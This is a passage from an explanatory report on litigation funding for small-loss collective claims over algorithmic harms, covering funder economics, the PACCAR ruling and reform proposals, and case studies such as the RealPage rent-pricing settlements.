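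The loss per person still matters at a later stage. People are less likely to fill in a form for £8 than for £800, and the Tribunal refused to certify the salmon claim partly because it expected few shoppers to collect their money. A funder has to consider this because it earns nothing from a case that the Tribunal won't certify.

The Civil Justice Council accepts that some claims will always cost more to pursue than they are worth, and gives small mass claims as a typical example. Outside funding does not solve this, because the funder's return adds to costs that already exceed the value of the claim.

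### A growing market, mostly for commercial disputes

The best-known figures on market size come from Westfleet Advisors, a consultancy that surveys funders of commercial litigation in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Big LitFi Report Is a Bit Skinnier This Year* (2026) reports that Westfleet found 39 funders, which committed $2.8 billion to new deals in 2025. A few funders committed most of that money. ABA Journal's *BigLaw's share of litigation funding dropped in 2025* reports 346 deals, so the average was about $8 million.

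The market grew in 2025 after two years of decline. Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction* (2026) attributes the increase to established funders investing more, since few new investors arrived. New deals in 2024 had come to $2.3 billion, 30 per cent less than in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Finance's New Money Fades in 'Tight' Capital Market* (2025). The 2025 total was still below that of 2022.

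These figures have limits. Funders report them voluntarily, and Westfleet publishes them without names. In 2026 it stopped publishing the total assets that funders manage, which its chief executive said was partly because opponents had used the number in bad faith. The survey covers American commercial disputes, so it is only a rough guide to funders' appetite for consumer claims in Britain.

Still, the typical deal is much smaller than the cost of a UK collective action. Legal Funding Journal's *Key Findings from Westfleet’s 2024 Litigation Finance Market Report* gives an average of $6.6 million for deals covering a single case in 2024, up from $4.8 million in 2023. The £8 claim would cost about four times the 2024 average.

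Omni Bridgeway makes larger investments. In the year to June 2026 it committed a record A$712.2 million to 43 new investments, an average of about A$16.6 million, and it ended the year with more than 300 investments running. It committed nearly half of the new money in the final quarter, according to a July update from Omni Bridgeway (2026), and had agreed preliminary terms for another 43 investments worth an estimated A$407.8 million. So at least one large funder is not short of money or of cases to fund.

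But growth of this kind may not help the £8 customers. Omni Bridgeway says its funding for companies is typically available only for commercial cases, except in Germany. A collective action over an algorithm is also a risky single case, and Chambers' *Litigation finance in 2025* (2025) reports that funders have been moving away from such cases towards portfolio deals, in which one investment covers several cases and gains from some offset losses on others.

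Some funders look for smaller disputes. Legalist, which uses software to search court records for promising cases, raised $415 million for low to mid-range cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legalist Trying to Stay a 'Niche' With $415M* (2026). However, a small dispute between two businesses is much simpler than a case over a small loss spread across five million people.

### Which AI-related cases have funders backed?

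Funders have backed at least five cases with some connection to AI, if disputes with AI companies and claims about personal data count.

| Case | Who is suing, and why | Loss per claimant |
|---|---|---|
| *iyO v OpenAI* | A start-up, over a trademark and trade secrets | Large |
| Social media addiction cases | More than 1,200 clients of one funded law firm, over harm to mental health | Large |
| *Gormsen v Meta* | Facebook users, over the price they paid in data | Probably small |
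| *Lloyd v Google* | iPhone users, over the use of their data | Probably small |
| *Prismall v Google and DeepMind* | Patients, over the use of their medical records | Hard to value |

The first has little to do with AI harm. Litigation Finance Insider's *Omni Bridgeway backs iyO in IP fight against OpenAI* describes a dispute between iyO, which develops a voice-controlled computer worn in the ear, and OpenAI, whose hardware venture used the name "io". iyO is a single claimant with a lot at stake, it had already won early court orders against OpenAI, and OpenAI can clearly pay. The case is close to ideal by Omni Bridgeway's own criteria, and nobody needed to discover a hidden loss.

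The social media cases involve many people, but the alleged injuries are serious. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder* (2026) found through public records that Flashlight Capital had an arrangement with the Social Media Victims Law Center dating from June 2024. The law center represented a 20-year-old woman who alleged that Instagram and YouTube had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. Meta and YouTube denied wrongdoing. Flashlight is also an unusual funder. Its founder says it accepts riskier, less lucrative cases and takes a smaller share of the award.

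More conventional investors hesitated over the same litigation. Martin Shellist of Virage Capital Management, which had not invested, called the cases "very novel" and expected them to take five to eight years to settle fully. He wanted to see which theories were winning and whether settlements were taking shape. Others worried that Section 230 would protect the platforms. A marketing executive who works with law firms saw funders' interest jump after Snap and TikTok settled with the woman in January 2026. If funders hesitate over serious injuries to young people, they are unlikely to be early backers of an untested claim about an £8 overcharge.

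The other three cases are British, and they show that funders will sometimes back claims worth little to each person. Respondents to the Civil Justice Council's review named *Lloyd* and *Prismall* as funded claims that lacked merit. The Council disagreed about *Lloyd*, noting that it won in the Court of Appeal before losing in the Supreme Court. *Prismall* also failed. The review also mentions the funding terms of Gormsen's claim, which is still awaiting trial.

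All three are mainly about companies collecting or using data, and none depends on showing that an AI system made a bad decision. The claim over Amazon's Buy Box is closer to the £8 example, because it alleges that an algorithm's choices cost shoppers money. It probably has a funder too, since funders pay for nearly all large UK opt-out actions. None of these cases concerns a biased hiring tool or bad advice from a chatbot. In each case the defendant is a very rich company with tens of millions of users, which is consistent with the funder's arithmetic.

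Secrecy makes it hard to say how complete this list is. Disclosure rules in the United States vary by court. Omni Bridgeway's role in the iyO case became public because a local rule in northern California required iyO to disclose it, but that rule does not automatically reveal the funder's terms. The Civil Justice Council wants parties in England and Wales to disclose as early as possible that they have funding, who the funder is and where the money ultimately comes from. It also complains that there is little data on how funding works.

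Funding for American class actions is particularly hard to trace. Lawyers there commonly work for a share of the winnings, so a law firm can finance a case itself or borrow from a funder against many cases at once. Omni Bridgeway says direct funding of group actions is more common in Australia and in European countries that don't let lawyers charge this way. A funder's money could therefore be supporting an American lawsuit over small AI harms without any public record linking the two. Known cases show that funders back some small-loss claims, but nobody outside the industry can say what share of funders' money goes to such claims.

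### Evidence from a funder's own records

Researchers can overcome some of this secrecy if a funder shares its records. *A Market for Justice* (Abrams and Chen, 2013) combines records from IMF Australia, a funder that later became part of Omni Bridgeway, with statistics on how courts processed their cases and how often later judgments cited each case. Abrams writes in a Cato Institute essay that IMF had more than 50 per cent of the Australian market. Litigation funding had been growing there for several years when the country's highest court clarified its legality in 2006.

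Abrams and Chen tested two predictions, that funding might reduce the burden on courts and that funders would pick the cases of greatest legal significance. Funding was associated with more litigation and larger caseloads, contrary to the first prediction. The second found some support, because funded cases were more prominent than comparable ones. They concluded that the overall effect on welfare was ambiguous.

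The finding about prominence is mildly encouraging for AI claims. A first ruling on whether a pricing algorithm can break competition law would probably be cited often, and funders might like such a case. But the study shows a correlation, which could have other explanations. Funders choose large disputes, and courts may cite large disputes more often whoever pays for them. Funding may also allow a case to reach an important judgment when it would otherwise have settled. Even a case that matters to lawyers may not address a serious harm.

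A newer University of Iowa study of 63 funded lawsuits found that courts were less likely to dismiss them and that they lasted longer, according to Bloomberg Law. The study has a similar difficulty to the earlier one, because either good screening or better-paid lawyers would explain the lower dismissal rate.

### Will AI make smaller cases fundable?

The most hopeful argument for the £8 customers in version A is that AI will make lawsuits cheaper. If software can read a million documents, draft legal arguments and analyse pricing records, lawsuits should need smaller budgets, and funders should be able to take cases over smaller losses. The logic is sound, but the savings would have to be very large for this case to be worth funding.

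Suppose that half of the £20 million budget pays for work that AI can help with, and that AI halves the cost of this work. The budget falls to £15 million. A funder that wants three times its money needs £45 million, still more than the £40 million that customers lost. If AI cut the cost of that work by 80 per cent, the budget would be £12 million and the funder would need £36 million. That would leave £4 million for the customers, or 80p each, which the Tribunal would be unlikely to approve. The whole budget would have to fall to about £6.7 million to leave customers half of their loss.

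AI may hardly reduce some costs, because the claimants would still need an expert whom the company's lawyers can cross-examine and insurance against having to pay the company's legal costs. The company will use AI too, and it may spend what it saves on raising more objections. Respondents told the Civil Justice Council that defendants already tend to outspend claimants by three to one.

AI could also help by making cases less risky or faster. If a funder could estimate its chances more accurately, or expect its money back in three years instead of six, it might accept a return of twice its outlay instead of three times. Version A would then leave customers half of their loss on a budget of £10 million, which is still a demanding target but much less so than £6.7 million.

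The evidence so far is mostly about how cases are picked. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Shaking Up the Mass Tort Industry* (2026) reports that AI helps law firms and funders save money and weed out weak claims in lawsuits with thousands of injured plaintiffs. Part of this claim comes from the head of a company that sells such software. The software could make unusual claims, such as those over an algorithmic overcharge, less likely to be chosen if it learns from past cases and few of them are similar.

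Cheaper legal work had not led to smaller deals by 2024 either, when Westfleet's average deal size for a single case rose by more than a third. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the average may still fall. The first small cases to benefit will probably be those where the company's records already show who overpaid and by how much, because the software can work from those records.

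## Are litigation funding agreements enforceable in the UK, and why does it matter?

A funder that takes on version B of the £8 overcharge may spend £20 million before it sees any return, so it needs to know that a court will enforce its contract if the case succeeds. In an opt-out case, the courts will enforce a litigation funding agreement that pays the funder a multiple of what it invested, but not one that pays a percentage of the damages. This distinction comes from a 2023 Supreme Court judgment known as PACCAR. The government has promised to change the law, but as of September 2026 it could not say when.

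### How the Supreme Court reached its decision

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of PACCAR Inc and others)* arose from a truck cartel. In 2016 the European Commission found that five major manufacturers, including PACCAR's subsidiary DAF, had broken competition law. Two organisations then wanted to bring collective actions for truck buyers. They had to show the Competition Appeal Tribunal that they could pay their own costs, and DAF's if they lost. Both relied on agreements that gave a funder a share of the damages, and DAF argued that these agreements were unenforceable.

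Section 58AA of the Courts and Legal Services Act 1990 makes a damages-based agreement unenforceable unless it meets certain conditions. Everyone accepted that the truck agreements did not meet them, so the dispute was over whether they were damages-based agreements. Under the Act, an agreement is damages-based if one party provides "advocacy services, litigation services or claims management services", the other pays for them only if it gains financially from the case, and the amount paid depends on the size of the gain. A funder's percentage clearly fits the payment parts of this definition. It was much less clear that a funder, which only pays the bills, provides claims management services.

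The 1990 Act takes its definition of that term from other legislation, originally the Compensation Act 2006. According to Crowell & Moring's *Re-examination of UK litigation funding agreements now necessary*, the term covers advice and any other service connected with making a claim, including "financial services or assistance". Paying for someone's lawsuit is financial assistance with a claim, so on a plain reading the definition covers funders.

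Four of the five judges adopted that reading. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), they thought Parliament had deliberately chosen broad words. In 2006 the business of encouraging and handling claims was new and poorly understood, and Parliament wanted ministers to be able to regulate problems as they emerged. The broad definition did little harm in the 2006 Act, because a service was regulated only if ministers specified it. Its effect grew much larger when Parliament reused it in section 58AA to decide which contracts courts would enforce. The majority held that the words kept their 2006 meaning and that regulations from 2013 could not be used to narrow them.

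Lady Rose dissented. She thought the Act covered financial assistance only from someone who managed claims in the ordinary sense, such as a claims company that also lent its clients money, and not from an investor that only provided money. Legal Futures' *Litigation funding agreements are DBAs, Supreme Court rules* quotes her view that it was "most improbable" that Parliament meant to make all these agreements unenforceable without mentioning it. The Tribunal and the Divisional Court had both agreed with the funders' side. *Unpacking PACCAR*, a legal article on the case, says that courts, law reform bodies, MPs and funders had acted for years on the assumption that funding agreements were not damages-based agreements.

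The majority's reading fits the words of the definition better, though Lady Rose's is more consistent with how everyone had behaved. Neither side argued that percentage fees were good or bad for claimants, so the judgment gives no guidance on whether Parliament should allow them.

### Why the result is harshest in opt-out cases

Outside opt-out actions, a funder can still charge a percentage of the damages if it rewrites its contract to meet the conditions for damages-based agreements. For most types of case, these conditions include a limit of 50 per cent.

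A funder cannot enforce an agreement that pays it a share of the damages in an opt-out action. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Funding enforceability)* (2024) quotes section 47C(8) of the Competition Act 1998, under which a damages-based agreement "is unenforceable if it relates to opt-out collective proceedings". The ban applies whatever the percentage. When Parliament passed it in 2015, it was generally understood to apply to lawyers who worked for a share of the damages. After PACCAR, it also applied to the investors who pay for nearly all the large cases.

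The ruling also gave defendants a new way to stop a claim early. Peyer (2024) wrote that the Tribunal was unlikely to let collective actions proceed if the representatives could not rely on their funding agreements. In the £8 example, the subscription service could defeat the claim by challenging the funder's contract, without having to explain its prices.

### The move to multiples

Funders responded by changing their fees from a percentage of the damages to a multiple of the money they invested. Defendants soon challenged the new contracts too, and seven linked appeals from cases against Sony, Apple, Visa and Mastercard reached the Court of Appeal. The harm alleged in one of the Apple cases resembles a hidden algorithmic harm. Justin Gutmann alleges that Apple added a feature to manage iPhones' performance after some had unexpectedly switched off, and was not open with users about it.

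Funding contracts are usually private, but the Court of Appeal's *Sony Interactive Entertainment Europe Limited v Alex Neill Class Representative Limited* (2025) quotes several. In Rachael Kent's case against Apple over App Store prices, the funder's fee is at least 4.5 times its outlay, or at least five times if the money becomes available after 10 March 2026. In one of the cases against Visa, the contract sets aside a sum for profit, most of which goes to the funder. The sum starts at 200 per cent of the outlay, and the percentage rises by 50 points every six months from January 2024 until the case ends. On an outlay of £20 million, the sum would have started at £40 million and reached £100 million by July 2026.

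These figures are the most the contracts allow, and the funders may receive much less. Under the Kent and Visa contracts, the fee can come only from costs recovered from the defendant, money the Tribunal approves as part of a settlement, or unclaimed damages.

The defendants used limits of this kind to argue that the new contracts were still damages-based. Suppose version B of the £8 claim settles for £50 million. A multiple of three entitles the funder to £60 million, but it can receive at most the £50 million settlement. If the case settles for £45 million, the most it can receive falls to £45 million. The fee then depends on the amount recovered, which is what section 58AA describes.

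The Tribunal rejected this argument in four rulings between November 2023 and March 2024. In Alex Neill's case against Sony over PlayStation game prices, it found that the contract set the fee as a multiple and that the Tribunal would decide how much the funder received. The Visa and Mastercard contracts were harder to defend because they expressly limited the fee to the money available, but the Tribunal held that a factor which "might have an influence" on the fee was different from the contract's method for setting it. It also thought it odd that, on the defendants' argument, a contract would be unenforceable if it protected the class representative from owing more than the case produced, but enforceable if it did not.

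The Court of Appeal dismissed all the appeals on 4 July 2025. New Law Journal reports that Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the main judgment, said the defendants' argument would produce an "absurd result" for funding in the Tribunal. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Funding fears allayed in Court of Appeal ruling*, the claimants and funders had argued that a fee with no upper limit could leave claimants with nothing or even in debt, although the rules were meant to protect people from excessive costs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms litigation funding agreements are not DBAs* explains that contracts based on multiples do not have to meet the conditions for damages-based agreements. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses challenge to revised litigation funding agreements* (2025) notes that the defendants might still try to appeal to the Supreme Court.

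Some of the contracts also include a percentage fee in case the law changes. Neill's funder is entitled to the greater of a multiple of the agreed budget or a percentage of the proceeds, but the percentage applies "only to the extent enforceable and permitted by applicable law". The Tribunal saw nothing wrong with this, because the clause has no effect unless Parliament allows percentages.

### What each contract rewards

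The two kinds of contract can produce very different results in version B, where 40 million customers lost £320 million in total. Suppose one contract gives the funder 30 per cent of what the case recovers, and the other gives it three times its £20 million outlay. Both amounts include the return of the outlay. The table assumes that the Tribunal lets the funder take its full fee.

| Total recovered | Funder gets under the 30% contract | Left for everyone else | Funder gets under the multiple of three | Left for everyone else |
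|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £15 million | £35 million | £50 million | Nothing |
| £96 million | £28.8 million | £67.2 million | £60 million | £36 million |
| £200 million | £60 million | £140 million | £60 million | £140 million |
| £320 million | £96 million | £224 million | £60 million | £260 million |

With a £96 million settlement, each customer would get up to £1.68 under the percentage contract and up to 90p under the multiple. With full recovery, each would get up to £5.60 under the percentage and up to £6.50 under the multiple. The funder's fee is the same under both contracts if £200 million is recovered. Since companies rarely settle for the full amount, customers might well do worse under the multiple, even though it is the contract the law allows. The multiple would give the funder all of a £50 million settlement, though the Tribunal would probably refuse to allow that.

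The percentage contract also rewards funders for increasing the recovery, while the multiple rewards them for spending more. Suppose the claimants' lawyers want another expert report costing £1 million. Under the 30 per cent contract, the funder recoups that cost only if the report adds at least £3.3 million to the recovery, even in a case that is certain to succeed. Under the multiple, the same £1 million adds £3 million to the fee if the case succeeds. With an even chance of success, that is worth £1.5 million on average to the funder, even if the report adds nothing to what the company pays.

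A funder paid a multiple also has little reason to hold out for a larger settlement once the offer covers its fee. If the subscription service raised its offer from £200 million to £250 million, a funder paid 30 per cent of the settlement would gain £15 million, while a funder paid the multiple would gain nothing.

Contracts can weaken the incentive to spend by basing the fee on the money the funder commits at the start, as Neill's and Gutmann's do. An extra report within the budget then doesn't raise the fee. But this gives the funder a reason to agree a generous budget. The Tribunal can object to an inflated budget, as it did in the salmon case.

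A percentage is also more attractive to a funder for risky claims with large damages. Suppose an untested theory about a pricing algorithm has a 25 per cent chance of recovering the full £320 million and otherwise recovers nothing. The 30 per cent contract is worth £24 million on average, slightly more than the £20 million outlay, while the multiple of three is worth only £15 million. A funder could make up the difference by asking for a higher multiple, and Kent's contract shows that some funders get five times their outlay. At that rate, the funder would receive £100 million if this claim succeeded, slightly more than under the percentage.

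Version A would not attract funding under a percentage-based agreement either, because 30 per cent of its £40 million loss is £12 million, less than the £20 million the case costs. Reversing PACCAR would not help these customers unless their case became much cheaper.

### The reform record

The Conservative government first tried to reverse PACCAR in March 2024, with a short bill to remove litigation funding agreements from the definition of damages-based agreements. The Court of Appeal paused the Sony, Apple, Visa and Mastercard appeals because the bill would have made them pointless. Then the government called a general election, and Parliament dissolved before passing the bill. The new Labour government decided to wait for the Civil Justice Council's review of litigation funding, and the court restarted the appeals in February 2025.

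The Council's final report, published on 2 June 2025, recommended legislation to reverse PACCAR for both past and future agreements. Including past agreements matters because many funders signed percentage agreements before July 2023, when almost everyone still thought they were valid. If the legislation covered only future agreements, a claimant who won under one of these earlier agreements might refuse to pay the funder, and a funder that had already received its share might face a demand to return it.

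The Council combined this with light-touch regulation, including the rules on funders' control and on disclosure of who is paying. It preferred courts to examine the terms in collective actions, and did not want a fixed cap on funders' returns. The two recommendations partly depend on each other, because funding agreements that are no longer damages-based agreements also escape the 50 per cent limit and the other protections for those agreements, so something else has to protect claimants from unfair terms.

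In December 2025 the government promised legislation that would not apply retrospectively. A month later it confirmed that it would also regulate funders. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws for the coming session, did not include a bill on litigation funding. In *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*, the journalist Neil Rose (2026) describes the "huge disappointment" that followed.

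The justice minister, Lord Lemos, told the House of Lords on 3 September 2026 that the government would make both changes "when parliamentary time allows", but gave no date. He said it was looking urgently for "a new legislative vehicle", meaning a bill that could include the changes, and denied that the Treasury was blocking them.

A July 2026 consultation by the Department for Business and Trade proposes a different route, which is to lift the ban on damages-based agreements in opt-out cases. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks this would need percentage caps, approval by the Tribunal at certification and protection for the class representative's independence. The consultation also proposes that representatives disclose early the funder's likely return and that the Tribunal indicate at certification what return would be reasonable. A funder could then learn, before spending most of its money,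 whether the Tribunal would accept its terms.

The justice ministry's plan would stop treating funding agreements as damages-based agreements, so funders could charge a percentage in opt-out cases even if damages-based agreements remained banned there. The business department's plan would lift that ban but still treat funding agreements as damages-based agreements, so a funder charging a percentage would still have to meet the statutory conditions. Lifting the ban would also let lawyers work for a share of the damages in opt-out cases. If the ministry's plan became law first, the department's plan would mainly benefit lawyers.

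The department has also proposed letting funders be paid before the class, which could matter a great deal for online overcharges. A contract that pays the funder from unclaimed damages works for the funder only if many class members don't claim. If the subscription service in the £8 example credited every customer's account automatically, the funder could receive almost nothing even if the case succeeded, because hardly any money would go unclaimed. Neill's and Gutmann's contracts have separate rates in case the Tribunal allows payment from another source. A clear rule that funders can be paid before the class would make automatic refunds much easier to finance, though customers would then pay the funder's fee out of money they would otherwise have received.

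The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, was also consulting in September 2026 on proposals for solicitors who use or arrange outside funding. These proposals might affect how funded cases are set up even if Parliament never regulates the funders.

### Has PACCAR reduced the number of claims?

Funders had to rewrite their contracts because of PACCAR, defendants challenged the new versions, and two years passed before the Court of Appeal approved them. The Tribunal thought the appeals had no real prospect of success but let them proceed because of the "continuing uncertainty" about whether the contracts were enforceable. Neil Rose also describes significant uncertainty in the market.

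Uncertainty about enforcement also makes funding more expensive. Suppose a funder wants £60 million from a successful case but sees a one in ten chance that a court will refuse to enforce its contract. To earn the same amount on average, it has to ask for about £67 million. The extra £7 million comes out of the customers' damages, although it pays for no additional legal work.

There is much less evidence that PACCAR stopped many claims. The funders in the Sony, Apple, Visa and Mastercard cases rewrote their contracts within a few months and carried on. Kent's case went to trial in early 2025 while the appeal over its funding was still pending, and her claim against Apple succeeded later that year. The total of 752 million class memberships at the end of 2025 suggests that the regime survived, but it includes claims filed before the judgment and is weak evidence about new ones.

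A fall in new claims, or a funder's decision to leave the British market, could also have other causes. The Tribunal rejected the claim against BT, which showed that a funder could lose its whole investment after a full trial. The rail-fares settlement attracted very few claimants. In *Merricks v Mastercard*, the Tribunal approved a settlement that the funder itself opposed. Since then, the *Evans* and salmon rulings have made certification harder. Any of these could deter even an investor who was happy with a return set as a multiple of its investment.

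In the United States, where PACCAR does not apply, funders' new commitments fell between 2022 and 2024. If British funding fell over the same period, at least part of the fall may have had the same causes.

A better test would compare the number of new opt-out claims in the UK with the number of funded cases that PACCAR did not affect, before and after July 2023. It would also check whether the number of opt-out claims recovered after the Court of Appeal's ruling in July 2025. A quick recovery would suggest that doubts about the contracts had been holding funders back. If the number stayed low, funders were more likely worried about losing or about how much the Tribunal would let them keep. The effect of the July 2025 ruling would still be hard to separate from that of *Evans*, which came five months later.

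PACCAR probably raised the cost of funding and delayed some cases, but the published evidence does not show that it caused a large fall in claims. If funders are now reluctant to back a claim about a pricing algorithm, the chance of losing and the small payouts in earlier cases are at least as likely as PACCAR to be the reason.

### Should Parliament reverse the judgment?

Funders and their supporters say that people with small claims have no other way to pay for them. Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that a funding agreement is "often the only option people have" in group and consumer claims. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot said that Alan Bates could not have brought his action against the Post Office without outside funding. Hundreds of sub-postmasters joined that action after faulty accounting software made it look as if they had stolen or lost money. The case is a good example of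 funding helping to expose harm caused by a computer system, but many of the victims had lost their livelihoods, so it is weaker evidence about losses as small as £8.

The argument that ordinary people can't sue without a change in the law was strongest between 2023 and 2025, when the courts might still have rejected fees set as a multiple of the funder's investment. The Court of Appeal has since approved those fees, so funders can now back opt-out cases under existing law. They still have reason to want a change because another court could take a different view, old percentage agreements remain in doubt, and some cases may suit a percentage better. These concerns about certainty and choice are less urgent than access to the courts.

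The best argument for percentage fees is probably that the funder and the class both gain from a larger recovery. They also protect customers when a case settles for little, because the funder's fee falls with the settlement.

Critics have reasons to keep the rule. Daniel Piccinin, the defendants' barrister in the Court of Appeal, warned the judges against solving a problem for collective actions in a way that left a "gaping wound" in the wider legislation. The rules on damages-based agreements began in employment cases, where research had found representatives taking between 5 and 50 per cent of people's compensation. The government introduced limits to protect these clients, who were often individuals with little bargaining power, from unfair and unclear agreements. Someone who agrees to give a funder half of their compensation may need the same protection.

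This argument is weaker for opt-out cases, because the Tribunal decides how much the funder can take from a judgment and must approve any settlement. Class members do need someone to check the terms, since they never negotiated with the funder and most have never heard of it. But a ban on percentages does not provide that check. It allows a fee of five times the outlay, which on a £20 million case is more than 30 per cent of the customers' total losses.

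Critics also worry that paying funders a percentage of damages encourages speculative claims. Mayer Brown, which often acts for companies, wants safeguards in opt-out cases to prevent an increase in marginal claims. The claim with a 25 per cent chance of recovering £320 million shows how this increase could happen, since it was worth funding for a 30 per cent share but not for three times the outlay. Whether funding such claims is harmful or beneficial depends on the claim. Some are weak cases that a company would pay to get rid of. Others concern real harms and look doubtful only because no court has ruled on a similar algorithm or because the company has the evidence. Neither funders nor the Tribunal can always tell the two kinds apart at the start.

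Parliament could allow percentage fees and still guard against their worst effects, for example by letting the Tribunal approve a percentage at certification, with a maximum in pounds. In version B, a fee of 30 per cent, up to £60 million, would give the funder £28.8 million from the £96 million settlement and £60 million from a full recovery. Each time, the funder would receive the lower of the two contracts' fees, leaving more for customers. It would therefore probably ask for a higher percentage or turn down some cases it would otherwise have paid for.

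## Do funded lawsuits uncover harms that nobody else has found?

Funded lawsuits mostly don't uncover new harms, judging by cases whose origins are public. Someone has to find the overcharge before a funder can back the £8 claim. In most well-known cases, customers, journalists or regulators raised the problem first, and lawyers then worked out which law it might break. The lawyers who sued RealPage may be an exception.

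### From an odd price to a legal claim

To find a harm like the £8 overcharge, somebody has to notice a pattern, attribute it to an algorithm, and recognise that it gives people a legal claim.

A customer whose subscription rises from £60 to £68 may notice the increase but blame inflation. Somebody has to compare many customers' prices to see a pattern. Even then, higher costs might explain the increase, so attributing it to an algorithm takes further work, such as setting up test accounts or talking to someone who worked on the software. It also takes a lawyer to recognise that the customers may have a legal claim.

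The search can fail at any of these steps. Thousands of customers might complain about a price without suspecting that software is involved, and an engineer might know what the software does without wondering whether it is legal. Claimant lawyers are best at recognising claims, and they sometimes help with attribution by hiring economists. Funders usually get involved later still, and many seem to want somebody else to have done all three steps first, as Therium's preference for cases that have survived an early attempt at dismissal suggests.

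### What the 90 per cent figure measures

About 90 per cent of UK opt-out cases are stand-alone, but this does not show that private claimants find many breaches that regulators miss. The Department for Business and Trade counts a case as stand-alone if no regulator has finished an investigation when the claimant files, even if one is under way. Its definition of a follow-on case mentions only findings by the CMA and the European Commission, so a claim that repeats a newspaper story or an American regulator's allegations is also stand-alone.

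In several of the best-known UK claims, a regulator or another company had raised the issue first. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Qualcomm in January 2017, four years before Which? did. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said in 2017 that BT's landline-only customers were getting poor value for money, four years before the collective action against BT. Germany's competition authority ruled against Facebook's collection of outside data in February 2019, three years before Gormsen filed her claim. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its App Store rules nine months before Kent did. The European Commission was already investigating Amazon's Buy Box when UK shoppers' claims began.

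None of these claimants had to discover the conduct, though they still had to prove that it broke UK competition law. The disputes involve famous companies and are well known themselves, so the earlier publicity is unsurprising, and less prominent claims might have different origins. The 90 per cent figure is evidence about how much claimants have to prove, but we can infer very little from it about who found the harm until somebody traces every opt-out claim to its first public source.

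### RealPage: from tenants' suspicions to a $360 million settlement

The RealPage case is harder to classify. The company's software suggested a rent each day for each vacant apartment, using data that included the rents nearby competitors actually charged. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published a long investigation of the software in October 2022.

Some tenants had already noticed odd pricing. Kaylee Hutchinson, a renter in Boston, learned early in the pandemic that her rent was going up even though people were leaving the city. When she saw a vacant apartment in her building advertised for less than she was paying, she wondered whether a computer was setting the prices. Her landlord was a RealPage client, but she had no way to check her suspicion.

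ProPublica's reporters connected such experiences to the software. Former employees told them that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of the software's suggestions. The reporters also examined a Seattle neighbourhood with 9,066 apartments and found that ten companies managed 70 per cent of them. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

Much of the evidence about RealPage was already public. Its website told landlords that they could beat the market by 3 to 7 per cent. When a colleague asked at a conference what part the software had played in recent rent increases, one executive replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." But ProPublica could not determine how much of the increase the software had caused, because a housing shortage was also pushing rents up.

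Five years earlier, in 2017, the US Justice Department had spent months reviewing RealPage's purchase of its main rival, then let the deal proceed. The department already had experience with this kind of software from a price-fixing case over airlines' shared pricing systems, which it estimated had cost passengers more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992. Jeffrey Roper, who had worked on such software at Alaska Airlines, later helped to develop RealPage's. Merger reviews focus mainly on whether a deal will reduce competition, so the department may not have examined how the software used landlords' data. Still, it had a good opportunity to find the problem and took no action.

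Five renters sued RealPage and nine property managers within days of the article, but Gary Smith Jr., one of the renters' lawyers, told ProPublica that the investigation behind the suit had been going on for more than a year. If so, the lawyers had probably noticed the pattern and attributed it to the software before the public heard about it. It is hard to know how strong their case was before the article appeared.

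By contrast, *RealPage at Center of ‘Collusion’ Among Lessors* reports that the claimants in a later complaint about student housing said the defendants' conduct had become widely known only recently, and credited ProPublica with the first comprehensive account of it. Claimants have a reason to say that conduct became known only recently, because American courts may allow more time to sue over conduct that a defendant concealed.

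Four law firms and the nonprofit Justice Catalyst Law filed the first suit, and ProPublica's report mentions no outside funder. The case is therefore better evidence that claimants' lawyers can investigate an algorithm than that funders will pay them to.

Many more cases followed. By early 2023, renters had sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords that, ProPublica reported, managed more than 1.3 million apartments. Private lawyers may not have discovered the harm, but they took it to court 22 months before the department did.

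The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, and could train its software on landlords' private data only if the data was at least a year old. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, described the judgment as barring RealPage from using confidential information to help landlords set rents.

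On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants in the renters' class action, worth $359,925,000 in total, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether they broke the law. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage itself among the settling defendants. The class action continues against other defendants, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. Washington, DC, has its own suit against RealPage and several landlords, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

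RealPage is an imperfect test of whether anyone would find an £8 overcharge, because people watch their rent much more closely than a subscription. Rent is most tenants' largest bill, and an extra 3 per cent on a monthly rent of $1,500 comes to $540 a year.

### Who found the harm in other cases?

In the UK claim over slower iPhones, different people took each of the three steps. In December 2017 an iPhone owner wrote on Reddit that a new battery had made his slow phone fast again. John Poole, whose company makes the Geekbench speed test, then compared the scores of many iPhones and found that the slowdowns appeared after particular software updates. Apple confirmed within days that its software slowed some phones with worn batteries. Gutmann filed his funded UK claim in 2022, more than four years later.

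People can find a harm much more easily when they see what the AI system produced. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues describe how users of FaceApp, a photo-editing app, objected online to a "hot" filter that reinforced racist beauty standards. They also mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer false information. The customer had the chatbot's answer in writing, could compare it with the airline's policy, and took the airline to a small-claims tribunal himself.

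| Case | Who noticed a pattern or problem? | Who attributed it to software? | Who brought a legal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
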